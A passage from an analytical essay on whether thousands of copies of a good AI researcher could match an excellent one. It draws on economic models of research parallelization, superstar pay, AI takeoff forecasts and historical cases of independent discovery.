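The psychologist Adam Mastroianni divides problems into weak-link problems, where the worst part determines the result, and strong-link problems, where the best part does. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one poisonous product does more harm than an unusually safe one does good. Music is a strong-link problem because people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. Mastroianni thinks science is also a strong-link problem because good theories survive in the long run and bad ones disappear.

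If he is right, the total output of 10,000 copies matters less than the best thing any of them produces. More attempts still help, but how much depends on how the quality of ideas varies. Suppose the quality of a good researcher's ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 100 ideas is 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical one, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 better. Suppose a great researcher's ideas vary just as much but are 2 standard deviations better on average. Good researchers would need nearly 200,000 ideas to match the best of the great researcher's 100. The 10,000 copies could produce that many with 20 ideas each. But if the great researcher's ideas were 4 standard deviations better on average, the copies would need more than 10 billion ideas.

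Many copies would do better if a few ideas were worth vastly more than the rest, which statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. One of Soares's readers simulated this and found that the value of the best result grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts. In all these cases, the attempts have to be independent, and attempts by identical copies may not be.

Somebody also has to recognize the best idea. Mastroianni estimates that scientists spend about 15,000 person-years on peer review each year, and says reviewers are less likely to approve novel or risky work. Copies reviewing each other could have the same problem.

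Wentworth argues in *The median researcher problem* that the typical researchers in a field, not the best ones, decide which ideas spread. He cites the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the experiments. Some people had warned about bad statistics long before, but the typical researcher did not understand the problem and practices did not change. He concludes that a small group of unusually able people can outperform an entire field. He offers LessWrong as an example, though one commenter dismissed this choice as self-serving.

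Other commenters doubted that the median researcher has so much influence, since laboratory heads and famous scientists have more. They also pointed out that seeing whether an aircraft flies doesn't take great skill. A crowd of good researchers is therefore most likely to overlook its best idea in fields where judging an idea takes as much skill as having it.

Not all science is a strong-link problem, either. A reader of Mastroianni's essay observed that much research answers small practical questions, such as how well a common drug works. For these questions, many reliable studies are more useful than one brilliant study, so the laboratory's copies might do better than its best researcher.

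### How far ahead the best are

A small advantage in ability can produce a large difference in results. One LessWrong contributor explains this by comparing theoretical physics with carrying water to a fire. Someone half as strong as the other carriers still brings half as much water. But a physicist who can solve only the problems that others have already solved contributes nothing new, while one slightly better than everyone else can solve one open problem after another. By this reasoning, the copies could be nearly as able as the best researcher and still achieve far less.

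A commenter replied that ability is not a single quantity. Richard Feynman became known for solving integrals that people at MIT and Princeton could not, and he explained that he had learned a different method from a book. His colleagues had tried the standard methods before they came to him. A varied group of good researchers might therefore solve problems that a single better researcher could not, but copies trained in the same way would all know the same methods.

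In another LessWrong exchange, two people discussed whether 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists would contribute more to science. The one who raised the question was 90 percent confident that the Einsteins would contribute more to theoretical physics, but only 60 percent confident for chemistry. The other broadly agreed, but thought many scientists are far more able than their fame suggests. The winner of a scientific race gets most of the credit, so people such as Hendrik Lorentz and Hermann Minkowski are much less well known than Einstein. He also argued that human ability seems to level off at the top, since about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is weak evidence, because few of those people had any chance to become scientists. The two left open the historical question of whether others would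 soon have made the same discoveries.

The most discouraging possibility for the laboratory is that great researchers do something different from good ones. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that Einstein was not a scaled-up version of a good student. Wolf got top marks at school but found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher. He could answer questions but struggled to invent new ones or to doubt what he had learned. In 2025 he predicted that AI trained with the methods of the time would similarly become "a country of yes-men on servers".

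Wolf expected AI to produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He would not count these as breakthroughs like Einstein's, because somebody else had asked the question. Recent proofs by AI therefore do not refute him, but an AI that opened up a new area of mathematics by connecting two old ones would. His argument rests mainly on his own experience and the lives of a few famous people, and it does not show that good researchers cannot learn to question accepted ideas with enough time.

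### What superstar salaries show

AI companies pay as if a few researchers were worth far more than the rest. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that the top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual pay figures of $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a superstar.

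It would be easy to conclude that the superstar is hundreds of times better. But the economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay under two conditions:

- **One person's work can reach a large market.** Billions of people can watch the same sprinter, while a plumber can repair only one sink at a time.
- **Quantity does not easily make up for quality.** Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and no number of slower runners could have taken his place.

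Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users. Companies also have limited computing power for experiments, so extra researchers cannot try everything.

In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much because they all get the same two insights.

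The example also shows how a modest advantage can justify an enormous salary. The superstar is only one and a half times as good at choosing experiments, getting three insights from every ten while the very good researchers get two. The very good researchers therefore need 15 experiments to get three insights. If ten experiments cost $1 billion, the superstar saves the company $500 million, so the company would come out well ahead even after paying them $100 million. Meta reportedly offered packages of that size.

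The laboratory could therefore make up for losing such a person by buying 50% more computing power or taking 50% longer. More copies would help only if they improved the choice of experiments. Epoch AI assumes that they would not, and in other economic models, too, each additional researcher of the same quality adds less than the last. But 10,000 copies could spend the equivalent of years discussing which ten experiments to run, and they might then find more than two insights.

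Epoch AI warns that a 100-fold difference in pay is not evidence of a 100-fold difference in quality. If the real difference is much smaller, an AI that imitates a top researcher might not speed up progress much more than one that imitates an average researcher. Companies also pay top researchers for knowing the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run and, in many cases, for managing teams. Companies that believe they are in a race will pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning.

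Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, thinks stars in the arts are often no more talented than many artists with far less success. If this is partly true of AI researchers, their salaries are even weaker evidence of ability. The salaries still suggest that companies don't believe they could get the same results by hiring more people at lower pay, although the companies may be wrong.

### Whether there is already enough competent labour

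Companies may pay a few people so much because they already have all the merely competent researchers they can use. A sceptic argued this to Greenblatt on LessWrong shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model. Greenblatt had suggested that AI engineers who cost almost nothing and worked ten times as fast as people might raise the productivity of a company's research staff as much as making everyone on it work ten times as fast.

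The sceptic replied that AI companies have vast sums of money and would already have hired more engineers if they needed them. Academics and open-source programmers also try many small experiments and publish the results. He argued that the companies instead lack computing power and the research taste of senior staff. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and a new method also has to work with all the other methods in a complicated training system. He expected AI engineers to at most double the productivity of research staff.

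Greenblatt thought that engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research. Many people have reasonable taste, he said, and companies seem to want fast, capable engineers about as much as research scientists. He also gave three reasons why the copies would be worth more than extra employees:

- **Speed.** Companies cannot hire people who work ten times as fast, day and night, so their present hiring does not show how much such workers would be worth.
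- **Vast quantity.** With enough labour, a senior researcher can demand much more preparation from each worker and reject most of what they produce.
- **Copying after training.** A senior researcher would have to train only one AI, and a month of training would give it ten months of experience at its own speed.

These points partly answer another participant, an experienced software developer who had never led a team more than about five times as productive as he was alone. Managing junior developers sometimes took him longer than doing the work himself would have. Even if he had to train only one AI, somebody would still have to decide what the copies should do and judge the results.

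The disagreement is about how much of the work depends on the best researchers. If their judgement and the experiments they have to wait for take up half the time, doing everything else instantly would only double the speed of research. A tenfold increase is possible only if those two things take up a tenth of the time or less.

The two sides also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. One participant cited studies in which newer algorithms outperformed older ones on small models as well as large ones. The sceptic answered that the advantage may be much greater on large models. For example, training a model by rewarding correct reasoning works only if the model sometimes reaches the right answer. With a model as weak as GPT-2, the method would have looked almost useless, and it would have taken good judgement to see its promise.

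He saw almost no improvement in this kind of judgement between GPT-3 and o1, the newest model he considered. That assessment is now out of date, and Chan and colleagues give examples of AI systems predicting the success of research ideas better than experts, which is evidence against his view. He also said that an AI able to pick out the best ideas reliably would make human researchers unnecessary, so he left open the possibility that AI could gain this skill.

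Greenblatt estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one employee's salary. Another participant calculated that spending the same amount on computing would give each copy roughly one advanced chip to run its experiments while it waited. He asked whether the copies would achieve more than a few top researchers with tens of thousands of chips for months at a time. Greenblatt expected companies to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the copies, but that would still give each copy only a handful of chips. The laboratory could instead give all the chips to the few most promising proposals, but it would then need someone who could identify those proposals.

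## The view that numbers and quality trade at a rate

Economic models of AI research usually imply a rate at which more researchers can substitute for better ones, although few make it explicit. If a laboratory knows how much faster it progresses with more researchers, and how much faster with better ones, it can work out how many good researchers would equal a team of excellent ones. Depending on the assumptions, it might need 14 or 450 times as many people. There may also be a limit beyond which no number is enough.

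### Why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

The calculation starts from the parallelization exponent λ, defined so that *N* times as many researchers make progress *N*^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double the speed, and if λ is 0, extra researchers do not speed up progress.

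λ is below 1 partly because people working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set λ at 0.75, following a study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, 100 times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast. They also cite some evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5.

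λ is hard to measure because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology progressed at roughly the same rate. Crowding and harder problems could each explain this. Only crowding matters when comparing a large good team with a small excellent one, since both would face the same problems.

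Part of the apparent crowding may come from hiring. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the most able people become researchers first, so average ability falls as a field grows. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent crowding to this decline. Copies of an AI do not get worse as their number rises. If that removed half of the gap between λ and 1, a λ of 0.75 would become about 0.88. But copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ again.

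Extra researchers also have to share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this by halving their exponent for duplicated work, which is 0.6, because they attribute half of the progress in AI software to researchers' work and half to the computing power for experiments. The combined exponent is 0.3, so 30 times as many copies with no extra chips for experiments would speed up progress only 2.8 times. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6, and their range for the combined exponent is 0.15 to 0.6. From here on, λ means this combined exponent wherever the supply of chips is fixed.

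Speeding up copies does not make them duplicate each other's work, although a fast copy still has to wait for chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore apply only the exponent of 0.5 to speed, so copies that think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast. By their figures, a laboratory that could not speed up its copies would need 290 times as many of them to get the same gain.

### The exchange rate

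Suppose a team of excellent researchers makes progress *M* times as fast as a team of good researchers with the same number of people and the same chips. If the good team grows to *N* times its size, it progresses *N*^λ times as fast as before. It catches up when *N*^λ = *M*, and raising both sides to the power 1/λ gives

*N* = *M*^(1/λ)

The table shows how many times larger the good team has to be.

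| λ | Excellent team is 2 times as fast | 6.25 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 14 | 27 |
| 0.37 | 6.5 | 140 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 450 | 2,200 |

The 6.25 figure comes from a small survey in which people from leading AI companies compared a company where everyone is as good as its best researcher with one where everyone is as good as the median. Greenblatt and Lifland used 0.7 and 0.3 in their argument about slow corporations. The 0.37 figure follows from Davidson's illustrative example, in which tripling the number of people makes progress 1.5 times as fast.

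At human speed, the laboratory's 10,000 copies are worth about 730 excellent researchers if λ is 0.7 and 22 if it is 0.3. At 0.15, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, it would take 200,000 copies to match one excellent researcher, so the laboratory's 10,000 would be worth less than one. A modest error in λ therefore changes the estimate greatly.

The formula compares only the total progress of two teams. If the goal is one discovery that good researchers would never make, *M* is infinite, and no number of them would be enough.

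### Pricing ability in extra researchers

*M* is hard to estimate for a genius because there are so few people to compare. Davidson instead starts from small differences in ability, which are easier to observe, and adds them up.

In his illustration, raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation helps as much as having three times as many of them, and either change speeds up progress 1.5 times. He then assumes that each further standard deviation helps by the same factor. Raising ability by two standard deviations is then equivalent to having 9 times as many researchers and speeds up progress 2.25 times, while raising it by three is equivalent to having 27 times as many and speeds up progress 3.4 times. On these assumptions, a researcher who makes progress ten times as fast as the average is between five and six standard deviations above it, and matching that pace would take about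 500 average researchers.

Davidson concedes that this last figure may be fictional, because a super-genius might achieve what no number of average people could. But he thinks his forecasts don't depend on what 500 average people could really do, because they require only that the first standard deviation is worth about what he estimates and that the later ones are worth as much as the first.

His model makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel out. It converts gains in ability into extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit. He considers the second assumption extremely unrealistic for literal copies. But when AI systems improve, most of the "copies" in his equations stand for greater ability, which more plausibly keeps helping.

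This defence does not work for the laboratory in the example, because its copies are literal copies and their ability does not improve. Davidson's rate can express how much better a new model is, as horsepower expresses the power of an engine, but it does not follow that 500 copies of a competent researcher could do the work of a genius.

The rate at which ability trades for numbers is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if a laboratory doubles the efficiency of training and uses the gain to train a better model, the result is worth about four times as many copies. Estimates based on small machine-learning experiments are a little over three times, and those based on studies of human productivity are nearly six. Davidson's assumptions implied that ten times as much effective computing power in training would make AI researchers progress four times as fast, but when he checked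 this against the survey of AI company staff, he calculated only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given ability too much weight.

The opposite error is possible too, because someone slightly better than everyone else can solve problems that nobody else can. Davidson guesses that comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best might therefore show as large a gain as comparing the median with the best. If steps near the top are worth more than steps in the middle, a chain of equal steps underestimates how many competent researchers it would take to replace a genius.

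### Thirty times the speed and thirty times the copies

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) was written to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. It estimates how much faster AI software would improve if OpenBrain had an AI as good as its best researcher, with 30 copies for every human researcher and each copy working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the present company and changed number, speed and quality one at a time.

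| Change | Effect on the pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times (range 1.5 to 6) |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times (range 1.25 to 5) |
| The researchers are less varied | 0.28 to 0.95 times |
| All changes together | 26 times (range 8 to 139) |

Faster researchers lose most of their advantage because experiments need computing power. If a company's researchers work 30 times as fast and it buys no more chips, they have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60 percent of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on large experiments.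 They calculated that a thirtieth of the computing power would leave researchers at 22 percent of their speed, which reduces the 30-fold speedup to about 7. Their formula actually gives 26 percent and a speedup of nearly 8, but this difference matters little compared with their guess about large experiments.

More researchers, by contrast, help because a company with 30 times as much labour can think harder about the design of each experiment, watch it as it runs, and stop it once the next one would be more informative. It can also pursue theory and other work that needs few chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed such uses to reach their figure of 3, which implies a λ of 0.32, close to the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden assume.

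For quality, they asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. Their own guess was 4 times, and the median of the eight answers was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent people, so they assumed it is halfway between the two extremes and took the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25.

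The allowance for lost variety, which covers blind spots that all the copies share, is in their words a wild guess.

These figures suggest that speed alone could roughly make up for ordinary ability. A company of median researchers would make 7 times as much progress if they worked 30 times as fast, and 6.25 times as much if they were replaced by researchers as good as the company's best, working at human speed. If the copies already do the engineering as well as anyone and lack only taste, the best researchers' advantage falls to 3.25 times, which is less than the gain from speed.

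Adding the other factors leaves the result about the same. The estimate of 26 is for copies as good as the best researcher, so copies of a median researcher would make progress about 4 times as fast as the present company, after accounting for the loss of variety. A human company staffed entirely by its best people would make progress 2.5 times as fast. The median copies would be faster, but the ranges in the table are much wider than the difference. The comparison also covers total progress in software, and eight friends' impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence about what the best researchers contribute.

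Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for a less complete AI makes taste look more important. They imagine AI coders that are just as fast and numerous, and as good as the best human engineers, but that leave the choice of experiments to people. They expect such coders to make overall progress only 5 times as fast, even though the coding itself might be about 100 times as fast. If the AI also matches the best researcher's taste, they expect progress to be 25 times as fast. Some of that fivefold difference comes from better choices, and some comes from not waiting for people to make them.

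### Five interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine that 30 copies of every employee had taken over the company's work. Each copy would be as able as the original but think 30 times as fast, and the supply of chips would keep growing as it had in recent years. This scenario is close to the question about the laboratory because the researchers' number and speed change while their quality stays the same.

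| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take with the copies | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years; 30 years in 10 years | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 10 times at first, about 3 later |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 3 times at first, 5 to 10 later |

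The company would have 900 times as much labour, but even the most optimistic researcher expected only a 20-fold speedup. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more people to design them would not make an enormous difference. Another pointed to robotics, where AI needs data from the physical world and faster thinking does not speed up its collection. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular use, was an exception. It takes little computing power, and one researcher thought it was limited more by a shortage of skilled people than of chips.

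The researchers disagreed most about how much the copies could achieve with the same chips. Researcher 3 thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, while researcher 5 expected a gain of 5 percent. One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can gain by choosing better. If so, the copies would gain little from thinking longer, and the best researchers are worth less than their salaries suggest. Another researcher thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest. In that case, choosing well matters a great deal, whether the choice is made by a genius or by a thousand copies after long thought.

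One researcher doubted that extra workers would help at all. Copies might create work for each other, such as code review, until development "slows down the more engineers you add". λ would then be negative for large teams.

The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks and think the group represents people who expect fast progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the answers to check their own estimate. They started from an average speedup of about 5, doubled it because only about half of recent AI progress comes from software, and multiplied it by 2.5 to account for raising everyone to the level of the best. The result was 24, close to their other figure of 26. Both calculations use the same 2.5 from the same eight friends, so their agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it appears.

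Davidson and Houlden combined these interviews with other estimates and concluded that software progress would be 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. The copies they consider are only as able as the staff they replace. Such copies would fall behind a human company where everyone is as good as the best only if the speedup were near the bottom of that range.

### From extra workers to research taste

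The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since moved away from counting workers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier estimate eight months later, treats research taste as the main source of rapid progress once AI can do all the coding. Its developers consider taste a much more natural unit than a number of parallel workers for measuring how good an AI researcher is.

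In the new model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a company gets through experiments. Copies that write code can raise only the rate of experiments, and they do so less and less as computing power runs short. The equation for this rate is

*X* = (*a* *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *C* is computing power and *L* is coding labour, both after an allowance for diminishing returns, and *a* is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the formula approaches *a*^(1/ρ) *C*, a fixed multiple of the computing power. Unlimited coding labour therefore speeds up research by a limited factor, which the developers put anywhere between 2 and 201. If the true limit were 5, no number of coders could match a team that is 6.25 times as good.

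Taste has no such limit in the equation. Someone who picks experiments twice as informative makes twice the progress with the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already made this point in reply to the argument that the slowest step in research caps any speedup. Even if running experiments takes half of a project's time, choosing experiments ten times as valuable makes progress ten times as fast.

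The model puts the taste of a researcher in the top 0.1 percent at 3.7 times that of the median researcher. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. Davidson's illustration uses the same factor, but for ability in general. The developers also have slight evidence that the factor is constant across the range. In an informal survey with 12 answers, a standard deviation near the top was worth almost exactly as much as the average one between the median and the top.

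An early reader of the model objected that it averages taste over all researchers. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, losing one with 3.7 times the usual taste would lower that average by less than 0.3 percent. By this arithmetic, any large laboratory could easily do without its best researcher. The reader thought the best people must matter more because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something else but had not done so in time.

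The model's fastest forecasts depend on what its developers call a taste-only singularity. An AI with better taste does better research, which produces an AI with even better taste. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips or coders. This happened in 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's simulations in December 2025. With the median assumptions, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last.

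The first measurements make taste look even more important. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts and estimated how quickly it improves as the systems become more capable. Taste doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, a general index of AI capability, while Kokotajlo's settings for the model had assumed about 8 points. Putting the new figure into the model raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent. *TasteVal* calls these results naive extrapolations, and they depend on the untested parts of taste improving at the same rate as the tested parts.

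A laboratory whose copies stay at the level of good researchers would get none of this feedback. It would run more experiments and run them better, but the value of each would still depend on judgement that had not improved. It could use the copies to build a model with better judgement, but then a better model, rather than a larger number of copies, would have replaced its best researcher.

### A ceiling on parallel work

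Under the rule *N*^λ, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes, as long as λ is above zero. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

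He proposes a parallelization ceiling, a point beyond which extra researchers add almost nothing. The ceiling depends on the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise it, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for coordinating teams of AI agents would also raise it.

A ceiling on how many copies can do useful work may prevent them from ever matching an excellent team, and this matters most when λ is low. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people can find useful work for at most 10,000 copies, which is 100 times its staff. If λ is 0.3 up to that point, the copies can speed up progress by a factor of at most 4, so they will never match a team that is 6.25 times as good. If λ is 0.7, they can reach a factor of 25 and surpass that team.

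The limit can be gradual. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a version in which progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The copies do the most divisible work first, and the remaining work is increasingly hard to divide. If an extra researcher initially helps as much as with a λ of 0.75, *N* times as many researchers make progress 1 + 0.75 ln *N* times as fast. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress 13 times as fast, compared with 178,000 times under the usual rule.

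Under this rule, matching a team that is 6.25 times as good takes about 1,100 times as many people, compared with 12 times under the usual rule. Matching a team 10 times as good takes 163,000 times as many, and matching one 20 times as good takes about 100 billion times as many. It is hard to tell from past experience which rule is right, because they agree closely for small increases in staff and no field has ever grown ten-million-fold overnight.

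Trammell distinguishes two causes of the ceiling. Some steps in experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the sequence. Researchers also have to coordinate by avoiding overlapping plans and learning from each other's results. AI copies should be much better at this than people because they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects switching from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling once, perhaps by a lot, but a ceiling would remain.

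What happens after that depends on how fast the ceiling rises as technology improves. He describes three cases:

- The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers. It then makes no difference, and the usual models of runaway progress still apply.
- It rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly.
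- It rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automated research may then make growth faster, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the ceiling has, so history offers little evidence about where the ceiling is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit.

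His argument applies only to the number of copies, not their quality. Copies can become more intelligent, and he expects that developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team. Variety matters because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

### More copies or a higher limit

All these models except the AI Futures Model combine researchers' ability and number into a single quantity, research effort. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

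He divides research into many tasks instead. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power yields on the tasks that AI can already do, so greater efficiency amounts to more copies. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. The tasks complement each other, and people have to do the ones that AI can't.

More copies then help only up to a limit that capability sets. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let σ measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. With unlimited copies, the laboratory's research capacity is at most

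(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what its people could do alone. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise research capacity at most 6 times. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. The increase in the pace of progress is smaller than this, because researchers still duplicate each other's work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the number of copies even less influence. In its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI works so much faster than people that only the remaining human tasks take up time. Once AI does 90 percent of the tasks, human researchers can put ten times as much labour into each remaining task. Progress then speeds up only when AI takes over more tasks or the company gets more computing power, so further copies of the same AI have no effect.

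In Tadepalli's model, research stops if a laboratory lets its best researcher go and only that person could do certain tasks, because no amount of work on other tasks can replace a missing one. If the copies can do everything this person does, even badly, the laboratory can compensate by using more copies.

Greater capability isn't enough by itself either, because if AI learns to do more kinds of task but the laboratory can't run more copies, the same number of copies has to cover more work. Tadepalli concludes that AI progress can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

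He estimated both rates from recent data. For capability, he used METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI completes half the time, with length defined as the time the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Acceleration requires both the limit set by capability and AI's efficiency to at least double when total research effort doubles. The limit rises about 11-fold, far more than required, while efficiency rises only 2.1-fold.

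Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he does not regard that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 percent of the simulations. He therefore finds that AI research is more likely to run short of copies than of tasks the copies can do, even though he begins from the objection that a crowd can't replace Alec Radford. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which most of the five researchers interviewed considered the main obstacle.

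It also still assumes that, within each task, an AI that does outstanding work counts the same as one that does adequate work more cheaply. Tadepalli finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. It seems reasonable for writing test code. But if choosing what a laboratory should work on is one task, and AI can do it at all, then in the model enough mediocre choices are as good as a brilliant one.

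## How much past discoveries depended on particular people

Good researchers, however many there are, can replace a genius only if they would eventually have made the same discovery. If they would have taken two more years, the genius saved two years. Nobody can rerun history without Newton or Einstein to test this, but scholars have collected cases in which several people made the same discovery independently, and economists have measured what happened after leading scientists died or lost their posts.

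### Discoveries made more than once

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives examples including calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent discovery, which scholars now call multiples. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on a single inventor.

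The sociologist Robert Merton later found about 260 examples of multiple discovery. According to an essay quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, multiple discovery is itself an example of the pattern, because people have repeatedly noticed it since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton (1963) counted lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among the people who noticed it.

If two people made a discovery independently, losing one of them would have delayed it at most until the other made it. In 1961 Merton extended this to science as a whole. He hypothesized that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, so discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. In Brooke's summary, Merton's explanation is that somebody else would have made these discoveries too if the winner had not published first. Merton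 took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, because people who hurry to publish must expect a rival to make the same discovery soon.

This explanation is hard to test, because when a discovery has only one discoverer, others may have stopped looking once it was published. Merton's example of Henry Cavendish avoids this problem, since the eighteenth-century English scientist left much of his work unpublished. Others later made many of the same discoveries, but some took a long time. Cavendish measured how electric force weakens with distance about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law. He also found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Cavendish was exceptional, but better instruments had also made the discovery easier by Ohm's time. Ohm had a steady source of current, while Cavendish had judged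 the strength of a current by the shock it gave him.

Natural selection is the best-known case in biology of two people making the same discovery independently, and it is unusually well documented. Charles Darwin wrote out his theory in 1844 but did not publish it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Malay Archipelago, sent him an essay with essentially the same idea. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker arranged a joint reading of both men's work in London without Wallace's knowledge. Wallace had not seen Darwin's manuscript, but both men had collected specimens on long voyages and read Thomas Malthus on population. Without Darwin, the theory would probably have appeared at about the same time, but the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species* might have taken years longer.

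Historians have disputed whether Einstein was the first to find the final equations of general relativity, his theory of gravity. He presented them on 25 November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert had presented a paper on the same problem five days earlier, and for decades many historians believed that he had found the equations first. In 1997 historians reported that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated December 1915, did not contain the final equations. Part of a page is missing from the proofs, and critics have argued that the equations could have been in the missing part.

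Even if Hilbert did find the equations, he was not independent in the way Wallace was. Einstein had lectured to him on the problem that summer, after eight years of work on the idea that a freely falling person does not feel their own weight. Hilbert could perhaps have replaced Einstein in the last month, but that is little evidence that anyone could have replaced him in the eight years before. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists reached Einstein's equations another way, by treating gravity as a field carried by a particle. This suggests that someone would have found the theory without Einstein, perhaps decades later, although those physicists already knew the answer they were looking for.

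### Why lists of multiples can mislead

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected cases in which more than one person independently made the same discovery. They did not sample all discoveries and count how many had a second discoverer, so we cannot use their lists to estimate what share of discoveries someone else would have made.

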